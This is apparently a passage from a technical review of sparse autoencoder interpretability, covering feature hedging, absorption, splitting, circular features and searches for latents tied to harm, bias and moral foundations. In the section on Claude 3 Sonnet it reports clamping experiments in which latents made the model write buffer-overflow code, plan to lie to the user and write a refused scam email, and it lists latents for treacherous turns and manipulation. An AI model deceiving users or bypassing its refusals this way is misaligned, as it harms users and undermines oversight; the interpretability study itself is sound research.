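### Merging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. If a dictionary has room for a harm latent but not for a blackmail latent, the harm latent that best reduces the training loss mixes in part of the blackmail feature.

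In the blackmail example, harm occurs alone on 15% of tokens and with blackmail on 5%. A single latent pointing exactly along harm reconstructs the 15% perfectly but misses the blackmail component on the 5%, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards blackmail lowers the average to about 0.035. The average falls because squaring gives large errors more weight, and the tilt reduces the large error on the 5% while adding only a small one on the 15%.

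A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because blackmail never occurs without harm and the tilted latent is active no more often than the pure one. Features that only tend to occur together can also merge, but a strong enough penalty can prevent that. When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one can include a negative component of the other. A small dictionary's harm latent could therefore include a positive component of profanity and a negative component of cookery, depending on the training text.

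To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both it and an unextended copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the missing features, their decoder directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, this shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Hedging and absorption therefore occur at overlapping dictionary sizes.

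### Which features survive training

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming anything about the features in the model. For two latents, the condition concerns the second latent's activity, shifted to have a mean of zero and then rescaled to have a minimum of −1. The range of this rescaled activity while the first latent is off must include the negative of the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions.

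In the blackmail example, the child's activity is 1 on 5% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, which rescales to 19 and −1. Blackmail never occurs while the harm latent is off, so the child's rescaled activity is always −1 on those tokens. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so a dictionary with separate harm and blackmail latents, both active on blackmail, can be optimal only if the two latents share a direction. After absorption, the harm latent is also off on blackmail tokens, so the child's rescaled activity while the harm latent is off ranges from −1 to 19, and every angle satisfies the condition.

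Independent sparse features pass this test easily, as do mutually exclusive categories that are each absent at least half the time. Dorrell treats splitting and absorption as two ways of turning a hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting gives each child its own latent and drops the parent, while absorption also keeps a latent for the remaining cases, such as any harm that isn't one of the kinds with their own latents.

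Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 small dictionary and found no violations on text like the dictionary's training data. French text, German text and computer code did produce violations, so the test can detect them. The objective therefore predicts the lack of parent-child pairs in a trained dictionary, and Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that models lack hierarchies.

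Related conditions cover features that the dictionary leaves out. A dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular, which is another way to derive hedging. With unlimited latents, one optimal solution uses a single latent for each activation. Splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data, measured from the constant vector c, has its own latent, except for activations so close to c that they need none.

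The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the theory assumes an idealised dictionary without the limits of an actual encoder. Dorrell tested the conditions only on pairs of latents and on sets of up to 100.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder to reduce the incentive for absorption. Its dictionary of 65,536 latents contains four smaller, nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors of all five.

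Suppose the harm latent is in the first group and the blackmail latent is in a later one. If the harm latent doesn't fire on blackmail tokens, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither direction on those tokens, which adds 0.05 to its average squared error. Unless the sparsity pressure is strong, this increase outweighs the saving from having one fewer active latent.

At an L0 of 40, the nested design cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for the standard design, and training took about 50% longer. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, most of its scores held steady or improved, while other designs' scores often got worse.

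The less visible problem is hedging, which occurs because the inner dictionaries are small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two can partly cancel. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, multiplying the weight by a fixed factor at each step inwards. A factor of about 0.75 beat both the standard and the fully nested designs on several benchmarks, but higher factors did better on one closely related benchmark, and they couldn't explain why. They don't expect a single factor to suit every feature.

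*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a different cause, a sparsity objective that scores each sample separately. It reports less of both after adding a term for consistency across samples. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead learns an explicit hierarchy of latents.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues replace L0 with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the latents' activity. A rarely active latent is cheap to transmit but not free, so a split has to pay for the latent it adds. If a latent is simply on or off, with probability p of being on, it costs on average

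H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. Applied to the examples above, the two measures give:

| Features | Latents | L0 | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B, together on 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| A and B, together on 1% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Harm and blackmail | both active | 0.25 | 1.01 |
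| | blackmail absorbed | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| | blackmail sent only if harm is on | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The three-latent dictionary has a lower L0 in both of the first two cases. It has a shorter description length only when the features overlap enough, which at these frequencies means a joint frequency above about 2.5%. The description-length criterion seems sensible, since a combination that occurs far more often than chance arguably should have its own latent.

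The rule is of limited help with hierarchies. With ordinary latents, absorption also takes fewer bits than the hierarchy. The hierarchy takes fewer bits only under a different code, which transmits the blackmail latent's state only when the harm latent is on, and the difference here is about 1%.

Description length penalises extreme splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that describing a set of active latents takes L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength and D is the dictionary size. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, this is about 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the raw activation. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent per possible input, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the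 GPT-2 dictionary needs, but by a much smaller margin.

The experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents resembling small fragments. The method requires training and comparing many autoencoders, which would be expensive for a large language model. Handwritten digits are also very different from a concept like harm.

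### The effect on counts

The first two cases in the table have the same model directions and differ only in how often deception and money occur together in the text. The rule that penalizes extra latents gives three latents in one case and two in the other. The number of latents for a value concept therefore depends partly on how often its components occur together in the training text.

The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects whether a family of related features gets one shared latent or a separate latent for each member. *HiPACE* (2026) compares the two outcomes and calls the first "absorption", nearly the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' usage. If k members are active and each has an individual part of size α, sharing a latent adds kα² to the reconstruction error but uses k − 1 fewer active latents. The shared latent therefore gives a lower total loss when λ, the penalty per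 active latent, is above α²k/(k − 1). For five active members with α = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.31.

Both small and large dictionaries can misrepresent the features a model uses. A single harm latent in a small dictionary may blend harm with whatever tends to accompany it. Forty narrow latents in a large one may come from a model that does have a general harm feature, whose direction is spread across all forty decoders. No choice of L0 clearly avoids both problems. Shi and colleagues report that too few active latents lead to mixtures of correlated features, and that too many allow other poor mixtures.

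Training for sparsity distorts the space that the latents span less than it distorts their number. The "fraud" latent's direction is a + b, so the dictionary with three latents spans the same two dimensions as the one with two. Absorption also preserves the span, since harm and harm-plus-blackmail span the same plane as harm and blackmail. Hedging shrinks it, because a small dictionary with one tilted latent spans one dimension where the model uses two.

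## Why a concept with several dimensions is cut into many latents

In the deception and money example, each feature lay along one direction, and the third latent helped only because the two features occurred together. A feature that fills a plane or a curved set can be split even if it never occurs alongside another feature. Each latent writes a single direction, so the autoencoder must either keep several latents active whenever the feature is present or use different latents for different parts of the feature. Pressure for sparsity often favours the second option.

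### Days, months and irreducible features

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane between them, so a spread of points over a plane doesn't establish that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They look only at inputs where the feature is active, and call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

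- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts never occur together. Their example is a separate direction for each breed of dog.

If no rotation and shift achieves this, the feature is irreducible.

The circle of harms, with kinds spread evenly around it, is irreducible. Its coordinates u and v are not independent, because v must be 0 when u = 1, but 1 or −1 when u = 0. Rotating a circle leaves it unchanged, so rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent. The circle also doesn't break into lower-dimensional pieces, because a straight line meets it in at most two points. The coordinate h can be separated from u and v, because it equals 1 for every harmful text and a constant is independent of any other variable. If severity varied and scaled all three coordinates together, the harmful texts would form a cone, and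 h could no longer be separated.

Weekday representations in real language models look more like the cone. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of the weekday points measured intensity and the circle appeared in the second and third.

Real data never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the statistical dependence between the two axes of a plane, measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. They sorted the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the results. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for months 28th, and the one for years of the twentieth century 15th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples,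 and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method failed to detect them.

They also checked whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

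The circle also has points between the days. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" lay on the Tuesday side. These intermediate points strengthen the case for irreducibility, because if there were only seven isolated points, a line through any two of them would contain two-sevenths of the data.

### The covering theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how quickly the number of latents has to grow. Suppose a feature fills d dimensions and has size t, and that at most k latents may be active on it, with k below d. To reconstruct every value of the feature with an error of at most ε, the number of latents N must satisfy

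N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C is a constant that depends on d, k and the range of values the feature takes. The formula therefore gives a rate of growth and not an exact count. With one active latent, cutting the permitted error to a tenth multiplies the bound by 10 for a two-dimensional feature and by 100 for a three-dimensional one. With two active latents, the factor for three dimensions is only about 3.

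The proof compares areas. All values of size t lie on a sphere, and any k latents can reach only a k-dimensional slice of it. The points within ε of that slice form a thin band, whose share of the sphere is proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). N latents can form at most about N^k groups of size k, and their bands together must cover the feature's values. So N^k · (ε/t)^(d − k) must be at least some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the formula.

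The theorem has several assumptions:

- The feature's values include a whole patch of the sphere, however small. A curve in three dimensions or a handful of separate points does not qualify.
- The permitted error is small compared with the patch.
- The error limit applies to every value, including rare ones.
- Each latent takes whatever value, positive or negative, gives the best reconstruction.

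If k is at least d, the problem disappears, because d latents reconstruct everything exactly. The patch assumption also matters for concepts like harm. If a model stored eight kinds of harm as eight separate points, eight latents would reconstruct them exactly, and higher precision would not require more.

### Counting latents for the circle of harms

For the circle of harms, simple trigonometry gives the exact number. Suppose a latent points at one kind of harm, and a text's kind is at an angle Δ from it. The closest the latent can get to the text's position is cos Δ along its own direction, which leaves an error of sin Δ. To keep the error within ε, the text must lie within arcsin ε of the latent on either side. Each latent therefore covers an arc of 2 arcsin ε, and the full circle of 2π needs

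N = π / arcsin ε, rounded up.

At 10% error, arcsin 0.1 is about 0.1002, which gives 31.4, so the circle needs 32 latents. At 1% error, the result is 314.2, so it needs 315. ReLU rules out negative values. Dalili and Mahdavi allow them, which lets one latent cover two opposite arcs and would halve these numbers to 16 and 158.

Adding the harm coordinate h doesn't change the number of latents needed, which is still 32. The direction (1, cos Δ, 0) is at a distance of sin Δ from both (1, cos Δ, sin Δ) and (1, cos Δ, −sin Δ), so a latent that also writes h covers the same arc as before. With one active latent per harmful text, a dictionary could contain 32 latents for kinds of harm and none for harm in general.

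Allowing more active latents brings the number down sharply:

| Latents active on a harmful text | Enough for 10% error | Enough for 1% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 315 |
| up to 2 | 5 | 14 |
| up to 3 | 3 | 3 |

With two active latents, neighbouring latents in a ring can combine to reconstruct the kinds of harm between them. With three, the latents can point at the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle, along (1, 2 cos φ, 2 sin φ) for φ = 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point of the circle is a weighted average of these corners, so the reconstruction is exact. The model's three-dimensional representation of harm is the same in every case, but at 1% error it takes 315 latents if only one may be active, 14 if two may be, and 3 if three may be.

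### Extra directions under an L1 penalty

The sparsity penalty described earlier, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the active latents and sets no fixed limit on their number. Dalili and Mahdavi's second result is that adding directions lowers this penalty even when the dictionary already has a complete set.

Suppose the dictionary has latents along u and v, and a kind of harm lies halfway between them, at 45°. Reconstructing it takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A new latent at 45° can reconstruct it alone with a strength of 1. The first two latents could already reconstruct everything the new one can, but the new one lowers the penalty.

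Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a dictionary's latents are all perpendicular to one another, adding a latent in any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss. They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed size, that the penalty is not too strong, and that every latent takes its best value on each input. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

However, the benefit of adding latents shrinks quickly. With n latents spaced evenly around a circle, exact reconstruction takes an average total strength of tan(π/n) / (π/n). This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the penalty by 17%, but adding more beyond 24 can lower it by only another 0.6%. This is consistent with the results Michaud and colleagues got when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss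 kept falling slightly as latents covered smaller arcs, and it stopped improving only after dozens of latents.

### When one feature uses up the dictionary

Michaud and colleagues model training as assigning each latent to the feature where it reduces the loss most. A one-dimensional feature gains nothing from a second latent, so the next latent goes to the next most common feature. A curved feature can keep gaining from additional latents, because each one reduces its error a little more. If the curved feature is common enough, this may reduce the loss more than representing a rare feature would. Their main concern was that rare features could then be left without latents.

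How the number of features found grows with dictionary size N depends on two exponents, α and β. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and most new latents go to features that the dictionary already covers. For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation with one curved feature and otherwise ordinary ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

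Michaud and colleagues don't know which regime real dictionaries are in. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in two public Gemma dictionaries. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Their second estimate of α, 0.07 to 0.34, is based on the rate at which language models improve with size, and they call it highly speculative. They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, a value that would be low enough to cause trouble.

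The best evidence against the worry comes from varying the strength of the feature. When the points lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin instead of all at 1, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because each latent has a fixed cut-off. A latent that responds to the weakest examples of its own kind, at strength 0.5, must have a cut-off below 0.5. It then also fires on the strongest examples of other kinds, up to 75° away, so it can't specialise in a small arc. Strength also varies among real weekdays, and presumably among harmful texts.

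TopK compares latents with one another, so this obstacle may not apply to it. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features with 1 to 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents, a feature again took about two latents per dimension, from 2 for one-dimensional features to 32 for 16-dimensional ones. With 32 active latents, the smaller features barely changed, but the 16-dimensional ones spread over an average of 647 latents, and the autoencoders explained only 47% of their variance, down from 93%. Splitting therefore began abruptly when too few latents could be active, and it affected the largest features first.

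Very fine splitting looks uncommon in real dictionaries. If 32 latents covered a circle, neighbouring directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Michaud and colleagues looked for such close neighbours in dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar latents in two public dictionaries and counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of each group's variance. The median was 2.2 latents per component for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral 7B, far below the dozens that the circle would need if only one latent were active at a time.

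### Curved concepts in trained dictionaries

These checks look for latents with similar directions, so they could miss a curved feature whose latents point in quite different directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the concepts instead in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A concept manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a concept varies, such as the circle of weekdays. They studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias.

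They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and is active on all of it, like the three latents at the corners of the triangle. In shattering, each latent is active on its own region and few are active together, like the 32 latents on the circle. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no small group of them spans the whole manifold.

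Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five types, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and measured how much of each manifold's variance the best few latents could reconstruct. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents that the manifold's dimension would require. They conclude that the autoencoders dilute the manifolds, spreading them across more latents than necessary. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these latents would have little reason to suspect a continuous feature for time.

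They also tested ways to regroup latents that belong to the same concept, using the three best latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to group them correctly, while statistics on which latents fire together worked much better. This makes the two checks on similar directions less reassuring. Retraining a dictionary also changes most of its latents, but this doesn't necessarily change what they represent together. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly between different autoencoders, but the positions they jointly assigned to points on a manifold matched well.

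### Autoencoders made of subspaces

To address this splitting, Dalili and Mahdavi give each unit several directions. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, divides its decoder directions into groups of, for example, six. It works like TopK but selects whole groups instead of single latents. A selected group counts once however many of its directions it uses, so the sparsity limit gives no reason to split a circle across groups. A penalty also shrinks directions that a group doesn't need.

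In Mistral 7B, 77 latents in an ordinary public autoencoder responded to the names of months, compared with 8 groups in SASA. The 12 latents that dominated the representation of months supplied 28% of the activity among the 77, whereas two groups supplied 67% of the activity among the 8. One SASA group represented all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. The public autoencoder and SASA also differed in size and sparsity, so not all of this difference comes from the grouping.

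The months group also affected what the model wrote. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The event happened in May. The event happened in" and removed the group's subspace from the activation at the first month. The probability that the model continued with a month fell from 86% to 41%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 86%.

In a matched comparison on GPT-2, with 24,576 directions and 120 active, SASA also had less absorption. Its average rate was 11% on the first-letter task, compared with 22% for the best ordinary design, and 24% compared with 46% on ten families of concepts, such as countries and animals. The second comparison favours SASA somewhat, because it scores a group of six directions as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. In a fairer test, each design could use at most six directions to identify which member of a family a text mentioned.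 SASA was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best alternative. Its advantage on first letters depends on the settings, since one ordinary design did slightly better with 60 active directions.

However, SASA reconstructs activations less accurately than the ordinary designs. Dalili and Mahdavi put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it still predicted the next token, on a scale from 0% (activations set to zero) to 100% (original activations). SASA scored 98.7% and the ordinary designs 99.6% or 99.7%, so SASA's drop in performance was three to four times as large. Short descriptions also predicted the activity of its groups less accurately, at 83% compared with 86–88% for ordinary latents. A group's axes aren't meaningful in themselves, so someone still has to work out what its six coordinates represent.

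### The evidence for value concepts

Nobody has shown any of this for harm, deception or moral wrong. Engels and colleagues studied calendar concepts, and the ten families in the SASA tests were weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The closest Bhalla and colleagues came to a value concept was political bias, which they describe as varying along a single dimension. They did not include it among the five concepts whose effect on the model's output they tested.

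There is some evidence that values form a circle together, but not that any single value contains one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values, such as benevolence, achievement and conformity, in a ring with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Whose Values?* (2025) quotes a comparison of this ring to the continuous circle of colours. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 20 such values in several language models and compared the angles between them with Schwartz's ring. The highest rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match in order) was 0.51, in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. The version trained to follow instructions had a correlation of 0.33. Directions optimised only to change the model's answers showed no significant correlation, although they steered the model about as well.

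*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ten values. Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among the values' directions, whereas they would explain 22% if the ten directions were perpendicular and equal in length. The values clustered roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts.

These studies assume that each value has a single direction, so they can't show whether one value concept fills a plane or a curve. They also didn't count how many latents cover the ring. For harm, a researcher could adapt the "very early on Monday" test by writing texts that change gradually from threats to blackmail. If the activations for these texts changed smoothly, a larger dictionary could keep dividing the range between the two. If the activations jumped, the dictionary would need no more latents than there are separate kinds of harm.

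## Sparse autoencoder features for danger, deception, bias and ethics

Researchers have found latents for most of the value concepts they have looked for in Claude 3 Sonnet and several open models, but they have rarely compared dictionaries of different sizes in these searches. There is therefore much better evidence that such latents exist than that a broad one splits as the dictionary grows.

### Safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

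Templeton and colleagues searched for these latents mainly by running prompts on a topic through the model and looking at which latents fired. They often kept only the latents that fired on every prompt in a set, and discarded any that also fired on contrasting prompts. For unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity, using a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code. The latents they discuss in most detail come from the smallest and largest of their three dictionaries:

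| Concept | From the dictionary of 1 million | From the dictionary of 34 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe code | security vulnerabilities; code errors | backdoors |
| Bias | none | awareness of gender imbalance in professions |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic praise | "me too" empathy; sarcastic praise |
| Deception and power | secrecy | manipulation; treacherous turns; biding one's time; self-improving AI |
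| Dangerous content | none | biological weapons; scam emails |

Clamping a latent tests whether it affects behaviour. This means fixing the latent's value on every token at some multiple of the highest value it reached on ordinary text. With the security-vulnerability latent at five times its maximum, Claude wrote code with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the memory reserved for it. With the secrecy latent at the same multiple, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. With the scam latent clamped, it wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

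Clamping could also make Claude more truthful. Without clamping, when a user told Claude to forget a word, it said that it had, although a language model can't delete text from its context. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation made Claude give the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

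Clamping a latent usually had interesting effects only at values the latent never reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related latents normally fire together, and the researchers clamped only one. If they are right, the secrecy latent is only part of what the model uses to represent secrecy. Clamping a group of related latents at normal values would test this explanation fairly directly.

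Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with the difference in means on seven concepts whose latents they could find from one or two examples. For gender bias and agreement, the two methods steered the model about equally well. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latent changed the model's behaviour usefully. One or two examples is very little data for a difference in means, and they expect that it could match or beat the latents with more.

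One latent responded to harm in general, firing on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Researchers found it by asking why Claude begins its reply to a request for methamphetamine instructions with "I cannot". For each active latent, they estimated how much turning it off would change the model's preference for "cannot". The estimate multiplies the latent's activity by how strongly its direction affects that preference, assuming the effect is linear. The general harm latent had the largest estimated effect. On two unrelated prompts, the researchers also turned latents off one by one, and the estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true effects. The refusal result covers only one prompt, but it shows a broad harm latent contributing to a decision where a narrower latent, such as one for drug-making, could have ranked first.

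Many of these latents seem to track a topic, which may be unrelated to the model's own conduct. The strongest examples for the "treacherous turns" latent include text about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market. The gender latent fires on text about how many nurses are women. When the researchers clamped it, Claude continued a sentence about a nurse by using female pronouns and commenting on the history of the profession, so the output contained both the stereotype and discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

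### Looking for a split in the published lists

Templeton and colleagues count the split of only one latent, the one for San Francisco. Their appendix lists 90 safety-related latents with short descriptions, 68 from the largest dictionary and 22 from the smallest. Of these, the latents for biological weapons look most like a split. The list has one latent for biological weapons and warfare from the smallest dictionary and about seven from the largest, including ones for terrorist use, for accidental release or misuse of dangerous agents, and for making viruses more transmissible.

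That is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the latents by hand. None of the 90 comes from the middle dictionary of 4 million, which must contain plenty of latents for crime and violence, so the list reflects where they looked. To establish a split, they would have needed to search both dictionaries in the same way and show that the seven latents are close in direction to the single earlier one, or fire on the texts it covered. The list includes neither measurement. Two of the seven also have almost the same description, both about modifying viruses to spread more easily or do more damage. They may be near-duplicates, or they may differ in a way the descriptions don't capture.

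The bias latents have the same problem. The largest dictionary has at least five about gender, covering women in leadership, working mothers, masculine and feminine traits, women's abilities, and imbalance in professions. It also has separate latents for racial slurs and for slurs about sexual orientation or gender identity. The list includes no gender latent from the smallest dictionary, so readers can't tell from it whether these five replaced a broader one or represent things the smallest dictionary missed.

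For harm in general, the list is slight evidence against splitting. The smallest dictionary has a latent for harm and abuse, including drugs, credit-card theft and sexual exploitation, which closely fits the description of the latent behind the refusal. The largest dictionary also has broad latents. One responds to violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other unethical things, and another to violence, malice, hatred and threats. We wouldn't expect to find these if splitting had simply replaced the broad latent with narrow ones.

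These broad latents could still fail to fire on some texts where their concept is present, and descriptions based on the texts where they do fire would not reveal this. Templeton and colleagues measured how often the concept was present when a few chosen latents fired, and found that strong activity was a reliable sign of it. A test for absorption would need to measure how often a latent fires when its concept is present. They had more trouble measuring this because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about an abstract concept.

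### Moral foundations in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of moral concepts. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study covers seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters per model. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

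Yu and colleagues had a language model expand a standard set of one-sentence scenarios to between 216 and 242 per moral foundation. In one care scenario, a teenager laughs loudly at someone fumbling with their groceries. Another 216 scenarios break a social convention without being immoral. For each foundation, they took the difference in means between its scenarios and the convention scenarios, which gives one direction per layer.

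They then checked these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation between moral and non-moral posts. The separation was small, though they describe the foundations as "highly separable". Separation can be measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median AUROC was 0.61 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the worst. These figures slightly overstate the separation, since they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

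Some of the five directions are more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14 models, with their posts differing by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations along the direction between them. Sanctity was distinct from the others in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Yu and colleagues describe roughly three groups: care, sanctity, and a combined group of fairness, loyalty and authority. They still interpret their results as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct foundations.

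The separation existed before instruction tuning, which changed its strength. Tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in the smaller Llama model and reduced the separation for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

#### Latents for care

Yu and colleagues used public sparse autoencoder dictionaries for four of the models. Three of the dictionaries had about 131,000 latents per layer and the fourth had about 33,000. At every fourth layer, they took the ten latents whose decoder directions were most similar to each foundation's direction. A language model described what each latent responded to, based on the texts that activated it most strongly in a sample of 50,000 web documents. Human reviewers checked the descriptions of latents that the model had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

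The paper's main example of a foundation dividing into parts is care in the instruction-trained Llama model, which reportedly separates into latents for physical suffering and emotional distress. But the two latents come from layers 23 and 19, so they belong to different dictionaries and can't be two parts of a concept within a single dictionary. The paper's table also assigns the "emotional distress" latent to authority and describes it as responding to organizational management systems and processes, so one of the two descriptions must be a mistake.

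The tables contain better examples. At layer 27 of the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model, a single dictionary has six latents that the reviewers accepted as care:

- definitions and examples of empathy and compassion
- medical explanations of injuries and safety risks
- natural disasters and help for their victims
- harms and risk factors to health
- catastrophes that cause mass suffering
- grim statistics about suffering

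These results show several care-related latents in one dictionary. They don't show a split, because each model had only one dictionary size per layer, so there is no smaller dictionary in which to look for a parent latent. The count also depends on the search, which always returned ten latents per foundation at each layer. The category is also loose, since another of the Qwen model's care latents, at layer 23, responds to descriptions of healthy low-calorie food.

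#### Steering with ten latents

Yu and colleagues also steered the models and measured how their answers to a standard questionnaire on moral values changed. The questionnaire asks for ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the five options, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The steering vector was at most 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. With the original directions, the score for the matching moral foundation rose and fell almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 cases.

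For the four models with dictionaries, the paper compares each original direction (the "dense vector") with the combined direction of its ten latents. The combined direction had at least as large an effect in 17 of 20 cases. The paper presents this as evidence that sparse latents are "functional causal handles" on moral behaviour.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the ten latents in the sum were the ones whose directions were most similar to the dense vector, so their sum should resemble it too. Suppose each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the dense vector, and the components perpendicular to that vector are also perpendicular to each other. Those components partly average out, and the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.54 with the dense vector. If each latent starts at 0.3, the sum reaches about 0.71.

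The invented harm concept is an extreme case. The kinds of harm are spread evenly around the circle, so their positions on it average to zero and the difference in means between harmful and harmless texts is (1, 0, 0). A latent for a single kind points along (1, cos θ, sin θ), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that difference. The sum of ten such latents spaced evenly around the circle points along (1, 0, 0). Steering with all ten would therefore be identical to steering with the dense vector, although the model represents harm in three dimensions.

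The sum of ten directions is a single direction, so the experiment compares two one-dimensional interventions and can't show how many independent ways there are to change the model's answers about care. Steering with each of the ten latents separately could show this if some changed answers about cruelty and others changed answers about neglect.

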